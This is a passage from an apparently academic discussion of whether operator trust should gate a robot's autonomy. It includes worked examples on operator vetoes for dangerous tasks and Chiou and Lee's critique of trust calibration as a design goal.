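Trust must be below about 0.78 for c = 0.7 and below 0.5 for c = 0.6. A mediocre robot should therefore get less autonomy as trust rises, which is the opposite of what a trust gate does. No rule that simply raises autonomy with trust can address both interruptions and inattention.

Trust may not be the best predictor of whether an operator will monitor or interrupt a robot. Engagement in a second task affected interruptions of the shelf-picking robot more than trust did, and monitoring can decline without any change in trust. The operator's past interruptions, current workload and recent attention to the robot may be better predictors. The reply therefore justifies taking the operator's likely behaviour into account, but not treating trust as permission for the robot to act.

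A better argument for keeping trust in the rule is that ĉ can be wrong. An operator may smell smoke or recognise an unfamiliar hazard that the robot's sensors miss. Suppose a software test of capability passes the robot in 90 per cent of good situations and 20 per cent of poor ones, its errors are independent of the operator's, and the two kinds of situation are equally common. Using the test alone earns an average of 0.30 points per task. Also requiring the trust of the operator from the cap example lowers the average to 0.26, because the operator's mistaken doubts lose more points than the correct ones save.

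The answer changes when failures are severe. If the penalty for an unnoticed failure is 9 points instead of 3, using the test alone loses about 0.08 points per task, while also requiring trust gains 0.06. Giving the operator a veto therefore makes sense for dangerous work, if the operator notices things the software doesn't. If both rely on the same faulty instrument, as the officers and the alarm did on the *Royal Majesty*, their agreement adds very little.

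### Is calibrated trust the right goal?

Several of these remedies assume that trust should match capability. Chiou and Lee (2023) argue in *Trusting Automation*, a review of trust research, that this match should no longer be the central aim. Their criticism carries some weight because Lee also co-wrote the 2004 review that did much to make calibration the standard goal.

Chiou and Lee argue that researchers studying trust calibration neglect the relationship between people and increasingly capable machines, as well as system-wide results such as cooperation and resilience. They want designers to support a continuing process of trusting, in which the automation responds to people and helps resolve conflicting goals. On this view, people's influence on the automation matters as much as the reverse.

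The gas leak in Li and Zhang's rescue task shows why this might matter. Suppose the robot plans to deal with the leak, but its operator orders it to another building where a victim is trapped. The operator may know exactly how reliable the robot's gas sensor is and still disagree about where it should go. Neither a cap nor a more accurate trust estimate would resolve that disagreement. The robot needs to explain the danger, and the operator needs a way to tell it about the victim.

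A trust gate can only give the robot more or less freedom. It cannot detect why the operator objects, so the software may not distinguish an operator who overrides the robot because of the trapped victim from one who thinks the sensor is broken.

Calibration is still a useful goal when the task is narrow and success is easy to define, as with picking objects from a shelf. *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*, by Chiou and Jessica Lee, likewise contrasts newer, more interactive systems with older machines that performed well-defined tasks under human supervision. Chiou and John Lee's proposal is a framework, not a tested rule for setting autonomy. A responsive robot can still drop a wine glass, so its designer would need to know how often it does so before deciding whether to let it handle one.
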